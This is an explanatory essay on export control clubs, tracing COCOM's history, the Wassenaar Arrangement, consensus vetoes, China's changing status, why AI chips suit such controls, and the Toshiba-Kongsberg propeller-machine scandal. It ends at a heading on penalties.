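# From COCOM to the Wassenaar Arrangement: admitting former adversaries to export control clubs

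## How export control clubs work

An export control club, which diplomats usually call an export control regime, is a group of supplier states that coordinate which goods they restrict and to whom. The first in peacetime was COCOM (the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls), in which the United States, most of its NATO allies, Japan and eventually Australia worked together to keep sensitive technology from the Soviet bloc. It lasted until 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, has included Russia from the beginning. The governments that now restrict advanced AI chips have returned to excluding the rival, this time China. Whether a club works better with its rival inside or outside depends a good deal on the club's purpose and on which decisions need everyone's agreement.

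### A camera and its licence

Dual-use items are goods with both civilian and military uses. Businesses use thermal cameras, which form pictures from heat instead of visible light, to watch fences at night, and armies use them to aim. The US Department of Energy gives the example of a five-pound security camera that costs $5,400. A maker may need an export licence, which is a government's permission, to sell a dual-use item abroad. The items that require a licence are on the control list.

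The lists seldom name products. Evans (2014), in *Revising export control lists*, uses the same kind of camera to show how indirect the wording is. The European Union's list had an entry for imaging cameras whose sensor is a two-dimensional array of microbolometers (tiny heat detectors) responding to wavelengths between 8,000 and 14,000 nanometres, but none for "infrared cameras". A licensing officer has to decide whether the camera in the application fits that description, and then whether this buyer should have it. Most applications succeed. At the border, a customs officer checks the shipment against the licence. Evans argues that the system depends on three assumptions: that a state can define the items, that it knows whom to keep them from, and that it can stop them from moving.

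Clubs work mainly on the first of these. The members agree on a common list, and each copies it into national law almost word for word. Members generally understand that they may control more than the common list but not less. No treaty requires them to do this. Casey (2023) notes in *Export Controls—International Coordination*, a study for the US Congress, that analysts regard every past and present arrangement as informal because none has involved legally binding international commitments.

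### The fear of being undercut

A state that restricts an export on its own can lose the sale without keeping the goods from the buyer. Suppose two countries make the same $5,400 camera, and a suspect buyer wants a thousand of them, an order worth $5.4 million. If both are willing to sell, each has an even chance of the order, worth $2.7 million on average. If only one refuses, it earns nothing and the other takes the full $5.4 million, so the buyer still gets the cameras unless both refuse.

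Each country's choice depends on how much it would pay to keep the cameras from this buyer. (This counts the whole price as gain; the real margin is smaller, but the argument is the same.) A country that would give up more than $5.4 million will refuse to sell as long as it trusts the other to refuse too, so it needs only reassurance. A country that would give up $4 million would rather both refused than both sold, but if the other refuses, it does better by selling. A country that would give up less than $2.7 million has no reason to want the agreement.

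Thermal cameras followed roughly this course. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that licenses dual-use exports, dropped most licence requirements for simpler models going to 36 destinations, partly because such cameras were becoming available around the world. The bureau's *Critical Technology Assessment* (2012), a survey of 45 firms, found foreign makers throughout the Wassenaar membership and in countries then outside it, including China, India and Israel. Sales of the cameras jumped between 2009 and 2010, when the looser rule came in, but this is weak evidence for the rule's effect because sales inside the United States, which need no export licence, seem to have jumped too. In 2024 the bureau loosened camera controls again, for military users in some allied countries. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Removes, Adds Controls for Cameras, Systems, Components Exports*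 (2024) reported that it did so for the familiar reason of helping American exporters compete with foreign firms.

The larger claims about cost are hard to establish. Casey cites a 2007 Defense Department study which found that strict US controls had pushed other countries, many of them allies, to build their own space industries. Casey also cites analysts who dispute this. An earlier review for Congress estimated the direct losses from US export controls at between 0.007 and 0.2 percent of national income, a nearly thirtyfold range.

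A control imposed by only one country can still be useful. It can raise the price the buyer pays by taking one seller out of the market. Some controls are also not meant to deny goods to a buyer. For example, the United States bans the export by sea of horses for slaughter, and it can do that effectively without other countries' cooperation.

When a club's aim is denial, its members share denial notifications and promise to follow a no-undercut rule. A denial notification tells the other members that one of them has refused a licence. In its strict form, the no-undercut rule bars a member from approving a sale that another member has refused. In practice the rule can be milder. The Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) allow a member to license an "essentially identical" export after consulting the member that refused it. Essentially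 identical means the same chemical or biological agent, or equipment of similar specification, going to the same consignee. A buyer who tries again under another company's name would therefore seem to escape the rule.

The promise also achieves little if members don't report their refusals. GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2002), an audit for the US Congress, found that the United States had failed to report 27 refusals to the Australia Group over about six years. In each of the clubs it examined, between 45 and 65 percent of members had never reported a refusal. Some of them may have had nothing to report. Others, including Australia, France and Japan, quietly discouraged exporters from applying for licences they would not get, which left no refusal to report. The chair of one club thought a delay of even a month gave a buyer more than enough time to try other suppliers. Those figures are old,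 but a club based on voluntary commitments still has no direct way to make a member report.

### A named rival or a shared worry

COCOM existed to deny technology to a known set of communist states. Other clubs exist to keep dangerous goods from third parties that all members distrust. Suppliers formed one for nuclear goods after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and another for chemical goods after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran.

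It makes no sense to admit a rival to the first kind of club, because the club exists to restrict sales to that rival. The rival gains whenever a member fails to refuse a sale, so nobody could believe its own promise to refuse. As a member, it would also read the denial notifications, learn which of its attempted purchases had worried the others, and have a say over the list of goods controlled to restrict it. In the second kind of club, the buyer is someone else, and a rival may value refusal as much as the other members do. Washington and Moscow, for example, could be adversaries and still both want to prevent more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons.

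This works only as far as members distrust the same countries. Under its founding text, the *Initial Elements* (1996), the Wassenaar Arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states". But according to Casey, a senior US official said at the time that every member already had a policy against supplying Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea with arms and sensitive technology for military purposes. Each member decided for itself about other countries.

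Joining an export control club does not entitle a country to buy controlled goods from other members. Members agree on a common list of goods to control, but each government decides which countries to restrict, including fellow members. In 2002, for example, the United States still required a licence to export its most powerful computers to Russia, which also belonged to the Wassenaar Arrangement.

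### What one veto does

The present clubs all decide by consensus, so any single member can block a decision by objecting. This can weaken a club, but the effect of an objection depends on what is being decided.

- Adding an item to the list: one objection keeps it off. Members who want the control can still adopt it in their own laws, separately or together, but the objector remains free to sell.
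- Removing an item: one objection keeps it on, and since members are not supposed to control less than the list, the objection ties the hands of everyone who wanted the change. Around 2002 the United States resisted efforts by other Wassenaar members to drop or revise the measure of computer performance on the list. State Department officials worried that some of them would eventually stop controlling the items on their own.
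- Approving a sale: one objection stops the export. This arises only where the club itself rules on sales, as COCOM did with exceptions to its embargo. In today's clubs each government decides on its own licences, so there is no collective decision to veto.
- Admitting a member: one objection keeps the applicant out. China kept India out of the nuclear club in 2016, as de Salazar Serantes recounts in *Multilateral export controls* (2024).
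- Expelling a member: if consensus applies here too, the member facing expulsion can block it. Wassenaar's founding text puts all decisions under consensus and has no clause on expulsion.

A veto lets any one member of an export control club block changes to the existing rules. This keeps controls strict in a club that starts with a long list of items and a ban on selling them, but it leaves gaps when new technologies appear quickly, because a member can also block additions to the list. US officials told GAO that they saw the veto as an advantage because it kept the clubs from adopting proposals that Washington might oppose.

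### Who may join

Casey borrows the political scientist Robert Keohane's distinction between restricted and conditionally open clubs. A restricted club, such as COCOM, deliberately limits its membership to a few states with common interests. A conditionally open club publishes its principles and lets any state apply, provided it accepts certain commitments.

All four current regimes are conditionally open. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed in 1975, covers nuclear materials, equipment and technology, and includes both Russia and China. The Australia Group, formed in 1985, covers goods that could help make chemical or biological weapons, and includes neither country. The Missile Technology Control Regime, formed in 1987, covers missiles and drones that could carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and includes Russia but not China. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms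 and a broad range of dual-use goods, and its 42 participating states also include Russia but not China.

Existing members must agree on each newcomer, so they can keep a country out even when a club is formally open to new members. In the 2000s, China applied to the three clubs it still does not belong to. According to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, the applications stalled over members' concerns about China's proliferation record, and China then lost interest.

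The Australia Group is unusual because its rules let any state apply, but its membership looks rather like that of a restricted club. De Salazar Serantes, a Spanish diplomat who has attended more than thirty plenary meetings, considers it more efficient than the other clubs because strategic competitors never joined. One government similarly told GAO that agreement came more easily there without Russia. But efficiency in this sense means ease of agreement, and members can easily agree on controls that miss a large part of the supply. De Salazar Serantes acknowledges that China and Russia, as non-members, can sell many of the listed dual-use products, limited only by the treaties against chemical and biological weapons. But the group also has influence beyond its members, and *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025) describes its guidelines and lists as de facto international standards.

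States can also skip the standing clubs and adopt matching controls with partners they choose, an arrangement that specialists call plurilateral. The United States and 37 other countries did this against Russia and Belarus after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

### Why chips invite this kind of control

An AI chip is an advanced processor that developers use in large numbers to train and run AI models. It is a dual-use item because the same chip can run software for a hospital or an army.

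AI chips also fit two of Evans's three assumptions unusually well. First, a government can define them by measurable performance, as Wassenaar members have long done with computers, although the thresholds quickly become outdated. In 2002 the members raised their computer threshold from 28 billion to 190 billion theoretical operations per second, and a single AI chip now performs thousands of times as many. Second, a government has some hope of stopping chips because they have to leave a factory and cross a border, whereas anyone who holds a trained model can copy it as a file.

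The small number of makers matters more. A handful of companies design the leading chips, even fewer can manufacture them, and the chipmaking equipment comes mainly from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. An agreement among a few governments can therefore cover most of the supply of the most advanced chips and the machines that make them, and each government can monitor the others fairly easily. An agreement to refuse sales of thermal cameras would have to include suppliers on several continents, some of them outside any club.

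Evans points out that most goods related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons trade in small quantities, so controlling them has little effect on a country's economy, while controls on general dual-use technology can cover a significant share of its exports. Chips belong to the second group, so a country loses more by refusing a sale and gains more by making one that another member has refused. Controlled items can also be diverted, meaning that they reach a forbidden user, often through a third country. An AI chip is small and expensive, and a reseller abroad can pass it on at a profit after a lawful first sale.

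## COCOM, 1949 to 1994: a club that excluded its target

COCOM grew out of export controls that the United States had begun alone. By late 1948 the US government required licences for exports to the Soviet bloc and was asking West European governments to withhold the same goods. Western Europe was rebuilding its industry and would soon be able to make much of what American firms could no longer sell to the Soviet Union.

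Accounts differ on who took the lead. Wallerstein and Snyder, in *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy*, credit President Truman, who sent Averell Harriman to Europe to win over the allies. Casey credits Britain and France, whose officials had learned of Soviet progress towards an atomic bomb and in 1949 began negotiating with other European governments over a list of goods to withhold. The two accounts are compatible, because Casey also cites an American telegram of February 1949 that called it "most desirable" for the British to lead. American officials thought the talks were more likely to succeed that way. Britain also had its own list by then, and *Noel-Baker to Australian Government* (1949), a secret cable from London, reported that it was already preventing most exports of the listed strategic goods to Eastern Europe.

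The governments agreed on the framework in November 1949, and COCOM began work in Paris on 1 January 1950. A Consultative Group of ministers was supposed to decide questions of principle, while COCOM handled daily business. The ministers soon stopped meeting, which left the organisation to mid-level diplomats and technical specialists.

### Seventeen members and no treaty

The fullest public description of COCOM written while it operated is *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a study for the US Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment (1979). It lists seven original members: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined within months, Portugal in 1952, and Japan, Greece and Turkey in 1953. Spain followed in the mid-1980s. Australia joined last, some time after January 1988, when the Los Angeles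 Times' *Allies to Tighten Export Controls* still put the membership at 16. The Heritage Foundation, a Washington think tank, lists all 17. Iceland was the only NATO country of the period that never joined. Sweden and Switzerland, which made some of the controlled goods, stayed out because they were neutral but cooperated informally and somewhat unpredictably.

No treaty bound COCOM's members. The CIA's *COCOM Book Cable*, a short official description from the early 1980s, calls the arrangement a "gentleman's agreement" with no standing under international law. Only member governments could punish exporters, under their own laws, and COCOM had no penalty for a government that broke the rules.

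COCOM was also secret. *Cocom Feuds Over Trade to East Bloc* (Kempe and Lachica, 1984), a Wall Street Journal article, reported that its headquarters occupied an annex of the US embassy in Paris, with no plaque on the door and no telephone directory listing. The Pentagon had given COCOM its first photocopier the year before, and its annual budget was half a million dollars.

Washington disclosed COCOM's existence in 1953 because members of Congress kept complaining that the allies were doing nothing. The French government had been willing to have the information given out privately but had objected to publishing it. In a conversation recorded in a Truman Library document, an American official argued that the operation was no longer really a secret, and the French ambassador replied that he felt certain nobody in France knew about it.

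European governments were reticent partly because public membership might have provoked Soviet retaliation, and secrecy let them deny taking part. Some also faced strong opposition at home or doubted that their own laws permitted the embargo. In 1979 German officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that COCOM would probably collapse if national parliaments had to ratify it. American officials tried in the early 1980s to turn it into a treaty organisation, but gave up after West European delegates warned that their parliaments would refuse.

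COCOM never published its control lists. This secrecy made it easier for governments to join, but exporters had to guess at the rules. A patient reader could reconstruct the industrial list by taking the American list and crossing out the items marked as controlled only by the United States.

### Drawing up the lists

COCOM kept one list for munitions, one for atomic energy and one for industrial goods. Members seldom argued about the first two. Most disputes concerned the industrial list, which contained dual-use items such as jet engines, air traffic control equipment and computers. Through the 1970s it had three grades. Members embargoed the goods in the top grade. They could sell those in the middle grade up to a fixed quantity, and those in the lowest grade freely, provided they monitored how the buyer used them and reported the sale.

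The National Academies' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls*, part of a 1987 expert panel report, gives the tests for listing a dual-use item. Members could list an item if its main use was in making or operating arms, or if it contained unique know-how that would give significant direct help in making them. They could also list it if the proscribed countries had a shortage of it that held back their arms production and that they were unlikely to overcome within a reasonable time. An item listed under this last test no longer qualified once Soviet factories could make it, so the list needed regular revision even without political change.

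Until 1985, members revised the list about every three years. For the 1979 review, each government had to submit its proposals at least four months ahead, and others could respond with counterproposals. Two rounds of negotiation followed. After the first round, members received a draft of everything agreed, and two governments were then needed to reopen an item. The final list came into force after 60 days. From 1985, members instead reviewed a quarter of the list every year.

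American officials did most of the preparation. For each item, their technical groups examined who could make it, what military uses it might have, and whether a buyer could copy it by taking it apart. Other governments put less work into their proposals and mostly reacted to American ones.

The consensus rule covered both additions and removals, so the list stayed as it was whenever members disagreed.

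In the review of the early 1980s, American negotiators asked for about 100 changes, most of them to tighten the embargo. The Europeans questioned controlling robots, which they considered fairly widespread already. The British and Japanese pointed out that the Soviet Union could buy personal computers in shops in Singapore or Austria. By the summer of 1984, members had added electronics-grade silicon, printed circuit boards, large floating dry docks, spacecraft and some robotics to the control list, and the Americans had withdrawn many of their other requests. The United States' own control list was about a third longer than COCOM's.

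A government that expected a veto could also try another forum. In 1962 American officials wanted to stop sales of wide steel pipe for a Soviet oil pipeline to Eastern Europe. They knew Britain would refuse in COCOM, so they obtained a decision from NATO. West German firms cancelled contracts under pressure from their government, but Washington could not stop Britain, Italy or Japan from selling similar pipe. The embargo delayed the pipeline by about a year.

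Disagreement over removals kept old controls in place. COCOM's limits on computers dated from 1976, and members argued for years about relaxing them while computers became much faster and cheaper. The limits stayed until July 1984, when a compromise freed most simple 8-bit home computers, kept the ban on 32-bit models, and raised the threshold for large computers from 32 million to 48 million bits a second.

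The National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* argues that COCOM should require unanimity only for additions to its control list, because a single objection to a removal could force the other members to officially keep a control they no longer believed in, which they might then enforce carelessly. It gives no count of such cases, but the argument is plausible because COCOM relied entirely on its members' goodwill.

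### One request, from the exporter to Paris

A COCOM member could ask for a general exception, which was permission for a single sale of an embargoed item to a proscribed country, such as the Soviet Union. In 1977, for example, France could have asked for one if a French company wanted to sell an embargoed computer to a Polish steelworks.

1. The company applies to the French government and describes the machine, the buyer and the intended use. If it bought the computer from the United States under an American licence, it must separately ask Washington for permission to re-export it.
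2. French officials decide whether they support the sale. If they don't, the matter ends there. If they do, they submit it to COCOM.
3. The other delegations send the request to their capitals. In Washington, officials from the departments of State, Defense, Commerce, Energy and the Treasury examine it with advice from the CIA. They consider the machine's performance, the steelworks, and whether a country outside COCOM could supply something similar. If they disagree, the case goes up to more senior officials. A smaller government may consult its own manufacturers, some of whom could be rivals of the French company.
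4. Delegates discuss the request at a weekly meeting in Paris. They have 18 days to decide, followed by an automatic extension of two weeks, and after that France can keep extending week by week. They may ask for conditions, such as a less powerful machine.
5. If every member agrees, France can license this one sale. If the United States alone objects, COCOM refuses the exception.

Members considered 1,087 such requests in 1977. They approved 836 and refused 31, while governments withdrew 44 and another 176 were still pending. Refusals made up less than 4 percent of the decisions. The system looks less generous by value. In 1976 members approved sales worth $162 million and refused only $24 million, but governments withdrew requests worth $187 million, presumably in some cases because they expected an objection.

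An exporter could also lose the order because of delay. American officials were the slowest to answer, and auditors who examined 76 requests from 1977 found that some of these officials did not know the deadlines existed.

By the mid-1980s, the most advanced listed goods still required every member's consent. For some less advanced goods, a government only had to give COCOM 30 days' notice, and it could license others at its own discretion and report them afterwards.

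### A veto that rested on habit

The single-member veto was a custom, and in January 1959 members openly disagreed about it while rewriting the procedure for exceptions. CoCom's *The Revision of the Strategic Export Controls* (1959), the minutes of their meeting, records the argument. The American delegation had proposed requiring unanimous agreement, while the British delegation had proposed that the exporting country decide after taking full account of the others' views.

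The delegates avoided the problem by agreeing on a joint text that did not specify who had the last word. It allowed an exception only if refusal risked damage to the exporting country serious enough to override the security concerns, and it required "full consideration by the Committee". Britain then stated for the record that the decision belonged exclusively to the exporting country, as it always had. The Danish, German, Italian and Japanese delegates took much the same view. The American delegate said he would not try to deny any country's sovereign right, but warned that breaches of unanimity could seriously endanger the controls. The German delegate expected practically no departures from what he called the "unwritten rule of unanimity".

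Later in the year members were still negotiating over small shipments. CoCom's *The Review of the Strategic Export Controls* (1959), the minutes of a July meeting, records that Britain proposed a rewritten paragraph. The American delegate could not tell whether it changed the substance or only the wording, so the chairman combined the two versions. Everyone accepted the result, though the Americans' acceptance was subject to confirmation from Washington.

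The German delegate was largely right about unanimity. COCOM came to recognise a "national interest exception", which let a government go ahead with a sale after a refusal. A State Department official estimated in 1979 that governments had used it about 12 times in 30 years. But according to the Office of Technology Assessment, governments far more often kept an awkward case away from COCOM or settled it privately at a high political level. Britain did this when it first proposed selling Harrier jets to China. So an objection nearly always stopped a sale that had reached the committee, but nobody has a count of the sales that never reached it.

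### The heaviest user of exceptions and vetoes

The United States asked for more exceptions than any other member and also blocked the most. American exporters accounted for 2,178 of the 4,423 exceptions that COCOM approved from 1971 to 1975, or nearly half. American delegates objected in 30 of the 31 cases that COCOM refused in 1977. From 1974 to 1977, members refused 101 requests, none of them American.

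Other governments concluded that the controls served commercial interests. French officials complained that some members blocked a sale until their own industry had developed the product. Many Europeans saw proof of this in the case of a computer meant for TASS, the Soviet news agency. President Carter refused an American firm a licence to sell it in 1978, then reversed the decision in 1979. But a French company got the contract, so if the refusal was meant to help American industry, it failed.

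The exceptions have a more ordinary explanation. Computers made up 63 percent of the value of approved exceptions in 1977, and American companies led the world in computers, so they had more embargoed goods to sell. The National Academies panel looked for evidence, especially on its visits to Europe and Asia, that American officials had used the process for unfair commercial advantage, and found none. American requests had already passed a strict review at home before they reached Paris, which may help explain why none of them failed there. But the other members could not see into that review, so they had to take its strictness on trust.

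### How wide an embargo?

Many of these quarrels stemmed from a disagreement about what COCOM was for. American officials often wanted to slow the whole Soviet economy, on the grounds that it supported the Soviet army. Most European governments wanted to restrict only goods with a clear military use. They also had far more trade to lose. American exports to Eastern Europe fell from $350 million in 1947 to less than $10 million in 1952, when West European exports there were about $740 million.

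The Korean War settled the argument in Washington's favour for a few years. Researchers who reconstructed the embargo list from national lists and interviews counted 86 items in November 1949 and 285 in January 1952. After the fighting stopped, the Europeans pressed to relax the embargo, and the number fell to 170 in August 1954 and 118 in July 1958. It then rose, and stayed between about 150 and 160 from 1965 to 1976.

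COCOM's list shrank by nearly half between 1952 and 1976, and the value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. These figures complicate the familiar claim, made in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a 2025 article comparing COCOM with today's controls on China, that even a narrow set of controls expands over time. The list did expand when members felt threatened, and the number of entries is a crude measure, since one entry on computers can matter more than twenty on metals. The late 1970s offer better evidence for the article's claim, because American officials then began trying to restrict manufacturing know-how as well as finished products. Several allies objected that they had no legal power to control what an engineer might explain to a customer.

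In response to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, COCOM members tightened controls again by agreeing to allow no more general exceptions for the Soviet Union. The United States could in principle have achieved this alone by objecting to every request, but the agreement spared it hundreds of separate disputes. The ban did not cover Eastern Europe, although German officials had argued shortly before, in another context, that technology sold there might well end up in the Soviet Union.

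American officials proposed going further by banning sales of complete factories worth more than $100 million and, after Poland's government imposed martial law, adding oil and gas equipment to the list. The allies resisted both measures because they seemed designed to punish Moscow and had little to do with its weapons. In 1982 the Reagan administration also ordered the foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American firms to stop supplying a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. It withdrew the order within five months, after an uproar.

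COCOM nevertheless became more active in these years. Ministers met in January 1982 for the first time in 25 years, and by 1985 members had extended the list to chipmaking equipment, certain machine tools and software. The Americans got much of what they asked for when they could point to a military use.

### What kept the members in

The usual explanation for Western Europe's cooperation in COCOM's early years is its dependence on American aid. In 1949 the United States gave the region almost $6.3 billion, while the region's imports from and exports to Eastern Europe totaled about $1.8 billion. Congress tried to use this dependence in the Battle Act of 1951, which threatened to end aid to any country that shipped embargoed goods to the Soviet bloc.

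No president ever carried out the threat. The act allowed aid to continue if stopping it would clearly harm American security, and COCOM's exceptions provided grounds for making that case. When the United States consented in Paris to an ally's sale, it also gained a reason not to punish that ally. It is therefore unclear from the record how well the act worked. The allies may have held back sales because they feared losing aid, or Washington may have avoided a confrontation with them.

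American aid cannot explain why COCOM lasted, because by 1955 the aid had fallen to $2 billion, less than Western Europe's trade with the East, and COCOM continued for almost four more decades. The United States also applied pressure in other ways, but the effect is often hard to isolate. In 1975 the United States and Britain objected in COCOM to a $600 million nuclear power plant that a West German company planned to build in the Soviet Union. West Germany bought enriched uranium from the United States and feared losing that supply. The project collapsed the next year, officially over electricity supplies to West Berlin, and German officials and businessmen later disagreed about whether COCOM had approved it.

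The shared threat mattered more in the long run. The National Academies' *The Need for Export Controls in a Changed Global Environment* (1991) describes 40 years of broad agreement among the allies about the source of the threat. Even the French officials who called COCOM a relic of the Cold War did not question the need to keep weapons from communist states. This agreement did not settle how to treat computers or machine tools, but it gave members a reason to keep negotiating within COCOM.

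COCOM was also useful to governments that had doubts about American policy. At its meetings, each government learned what the others were refusing to sell, which eased the fear of being undercut. Some German officials thought the Japanese would be less careful without it. Japan found the list a convenient excuse for refusing awkward requests from Moscow or Beijing. Officials in Germany, France and Japan told the Office of Technology Assessment that they would restrict military exports even if COCOM disappeared, though their governments would probably relax controls on dual-use goods. COCOM could survive without penalties because its members already wanted to do most of what it asked of them.

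### China moves between categories

China was a target of the embargo almost from the start, but COCOM's members did not always treat it like the Soviet Union. In July 1949, before COCOM existed, American officials asked Britain to extend its controls on strategic goods to China, as Noel-Baker told the Australians. During the Korean War the members set up a separate China Committee (ChinCom) to restrict trade with China and North Korea. Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* describes ChinCom as a punishment for China's part in the war, whereas COCOM was meant for a long competition with the Soviet Union.

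For several years, members barred China from buying goods that they could sell to the Soviet Union, a gap called the China differential. It was probably narrower in practice than on paper. The Japanese delegate recalled in 1959 that members had interpreted many of the procedures more loosely for the extra items on the China list. Members abolished the differential in 1957 and applied the same controls to both countries.

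Two decades later, COCOM's members faced the reverse question of whether to treat China more leniently than the Soviet Union. China had fallen out with the Soviet Union and was opening its economy, and Britain wanted to sell it Harrier jets. West German officials warned in 1979 that COCOM might well disintegrate if it favoured one communist country over another. French officials said that special treatment for China would make a mockery of the security interests COCOM was supposed to protect. Both governments also worried about offending Moscow, a major customer. When the Pentagon pressed for easier rules for China in 1984, France and West Germany were still strongly opposed.

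They gave way in 1985. In February ministers approved faster handling of requests to export to China, and at the end of the year members agreed that each government could license certain equipment in 27 categories for China without asking the others. The Soviet Union remained under the ban on exceptions.

The change let China buy more advanced equipment with less delay, but China remained a proscribed country, with no vote on the lists and no seat at the meetings where members discussed its purchases. Because China had not joined, the members could have reversed the change without expelling anyone. Contrary to the German prediction, COCOM survived the new differential, and it outlasted the Soviet Union.

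## The Toshiba-Kongsberg sale and how well COCOM was enforced

COCOM's members decided together what to withhold from the Soviet Union, but each government was responsible for catching violators in its own country. In 1987 Japan and Norway admitted that companies in their countries had supplied a Soviet shipyard with machines for cutting propellers. The companies had lied about the goods to get export licences. American officials said the machines had made Soviet submarines much harder to hear. The sale caused more anger than any other breach of the embargo.

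### Eight machines for a Leningrad shipyard

The deal began in the autumn of 1979, as Wicken recounts in *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (1988), a study from the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies. A Soviet trade agency asked Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with a Moscow office, to find a supplier of large computer-controlled milling machines, which shape metal with a rotating cutter. Wako Koeki found Toshiba Machine, in which the electronics group Toshiba held just over half the shares.

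The Soviet buyers wanted four MBP-110 machines. Each stood two storeys high, weighed at least 100 tonnes and could cut a propeller up to 11 metres across. The buyers also insisted that the controllers, the computers that steer the cutting, come from Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, Norway's state-owned arms maker. Wako Koeki's trade with Vietnam had already attracted export officials' attention, so Toshiba Machine's usual agent, the large trading house C. Itoh, handled the sale instead.

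COCOM restricted such machines by their number of axes, the independent directions in which a machine can move or turn the tool or the workpiece. Members could sell the Soviet bloc a machine that controlled two axes at once, which is enough to follow a curve on a flat surface. The MBP-110 controlled nine, which let it cut the twisted surface of a propeller blade.

Both companies therefore misdescribed what they were selling. Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that it was exporting a two-axis model, the TDP 70/110, for an electricity project in Leningrad. Kongsberg signed its contract on 24 April 1981 and presented its controller as a two-axis version made for the Eastern market. The machines reached Leningrad's Baltic shipyard in 1983 and early 1984, and staff from both companies went there to install them and train the operators.

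A second order followed in April 1983. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) lists four five-axis milling machines, which Toshiba Machine disguised as drilling machines and sold for $10.7 million. The first four machines had sold for $17.4 million, so Toshiba Machine's sales totaled about $28 million. Kongsberg's share is less certain. Wicken puts its contract at about $2 million, while King's College London puts its business at $10.4 million.

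Toshiba later hired an American law firm to investigate its subsidiary. According to Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*, which summarised the firm's report, engineers showed Soviet visitors only the machines' simple functions during working hours and demonstrated the rest when the plant was empty. The deception did not need to be very elaborate, because neither Japan's customs service nor Norway's could examine a machine well enough to tell what it did. Both governments therefore relied on the exporters' own papers.

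The lawyers also found a motive. In the mid-1970s, Toshiba Machine refused a Soviet offer to buy advanced milling machines, and a French company, Ratier-Forest, apparently took the order. When the Soviet buyers came back, Toshiba Machine's president told the export manager to do whatever was necessary to win the business. When members of an export control club agree to refuse a sale, they fear that a competitor will take it. Toshiba had an obvious interest in blaming a competitor, but Norwegian police independently listed Ratier-Forest among the companies they suspected of breaking the embargo.

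Kongsberg made the sale partly for financial reasons. Its computer division was close to bankruptcy and specialised in the advanced controllers that COCOM banned. Wicken adds that many European engineers and businessmen saw the embargo as a way of protecting American industry, so they felt little obligation to obey it.

### A letter to COCOM

The sale came to light because the people who had arranged it quarreled. Wako Koeki dismissed its Moscow representative, Hitori Kumagai, who reportedly threatened to expose the deal unless Toshiba paid him to keep quiet. Toshiba did not pay, and in December 1985 Kumagai described the sale in a letter to COCOM.

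Pentagon officials said instead that they had pieced the story together from a series of clues. Both accounts may be partly true, but the dates make the letter the more likely starting point. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), an article by a CIA officer in the agency's journal, dates the first intelligence on the machines to early or mid-1986. By then the machines had been in Leningrad for about two years.

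The two governments took another year to act. Japan rejected the American allegations in 1986, and again that December on the basis of information from Toshiba. Norway's trade ministry reviewed Kongsberg's export applications in early 1987 and predictably found nothing wrong, since the company had written them to look lawful. Norway's defence minister later explained that earlier American accusations had turned out to be false alarms. After the ministry's review, the police searched Kongsberg's files and confirmed the allegation. In Japan, Toshiba Machine's executives kept to the same false story during the ministry's first inquiry, while employees burned records in the factory furnaces. It took a police investigation, after the press had reported the case, to disprove the executives' story.

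### How much quieter?

Navies find submarines mainly by listening for them. By the late 1970s, American listening equipment could follow Soviet submarines over great distances, but in the 1980s this became much harder. Some American politicians blamed this entirely on the sale and said the new propellers had cut the submarines' noise to a twentieth of its previous level.

The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (1987) makes a good case that the machines mattered. Most ways of quieting a submarine require a new design, but a navy can fit a better propeller to a submarine it already has. Computer control lets a yard repeat an exact shape without the small flaws that make noise. Most embargoed equipment was of limited use to the Soviet Union unless its factories could copy it, but one or two of these machines could make enough propellers to have a large effect. In a story consistent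 with this explanation, an American submarine reportedly followed a noisy Soviet one to port, and the Soviet vessel was considerably quieter when it came out again some time later.

Wicken gives several reasons to doubt that the sale explained most of the drop in Soviet submarine noise. The submarines had been getting steadily quieter since the late 1960s, and Norwegian defence researchers thought that the noise had halved every three years. At that rate it would fall to a twentieth in about thirteen years without any sudden breakthrough. The Soviet navy also introduced seven new classes of submarine between 1981 and 1985, which had improved hulls and engines as well as propellers. On nuclear submarines the main source of noise was probably the machinery, which a new propeller would not make quieter.

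American and Norwegian experts believed that Soviet craftsmen could make quiet propellers without the machines by finishing them by hand, as American yards still largely did, but too slowly to supply a fleet of about 300 submarines. The Norwegian government concluded that the machines had mainly increased the number of good propellers the Soviet Union could make.

American officials disagreed about why Soviet submarines had become quieter. The defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, blamed the sale. The navy secretary, John Lehman, put much of the blame on John Walker, a navy warrant officer who had sold secrets to the Soviet Union for 17 years. The two explanations are compatible, because Walker's information may have shown Soviet commanders how easily the Americans could hear their submarines, giving them a reason to buy the machines.

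The public evidence conflicts on when Soviet submarines became quieter, which should help show whether the sale was responsible. *Toshiba: Soviets Already Had Technology*, in the Los Angeles Times, cited one government source who said the submarines became silent only after Toshiba's machines arrived. Six months later, the same newspaper's *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reported that American authorities had contradicted one another on whether the propellers improved before or after the sale. Officials also came to suspect that the five-axis machines had made the submarine propellers and that the nine-axis machines, which had caused most of the alarm, had made propellers for aircraft carriers.

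Estimates of the damage ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion. They mostly represented what the United States would have to spend on better submarine detection, and much of that spending had already begun. The navy spent or budgeted $15 billion on new detection systems between 1983 and 1987. According to *The Toshiba Case*, many Pentagon officials used and leaked the CIA's findings to argue for more money for submarines and anti-submarine equipment. The machines probably let the Soviet navy replace its propellers faster, but the dramatic figures for noise and cost are not reliable measures of the machines' effect.

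### Penalties in three countries

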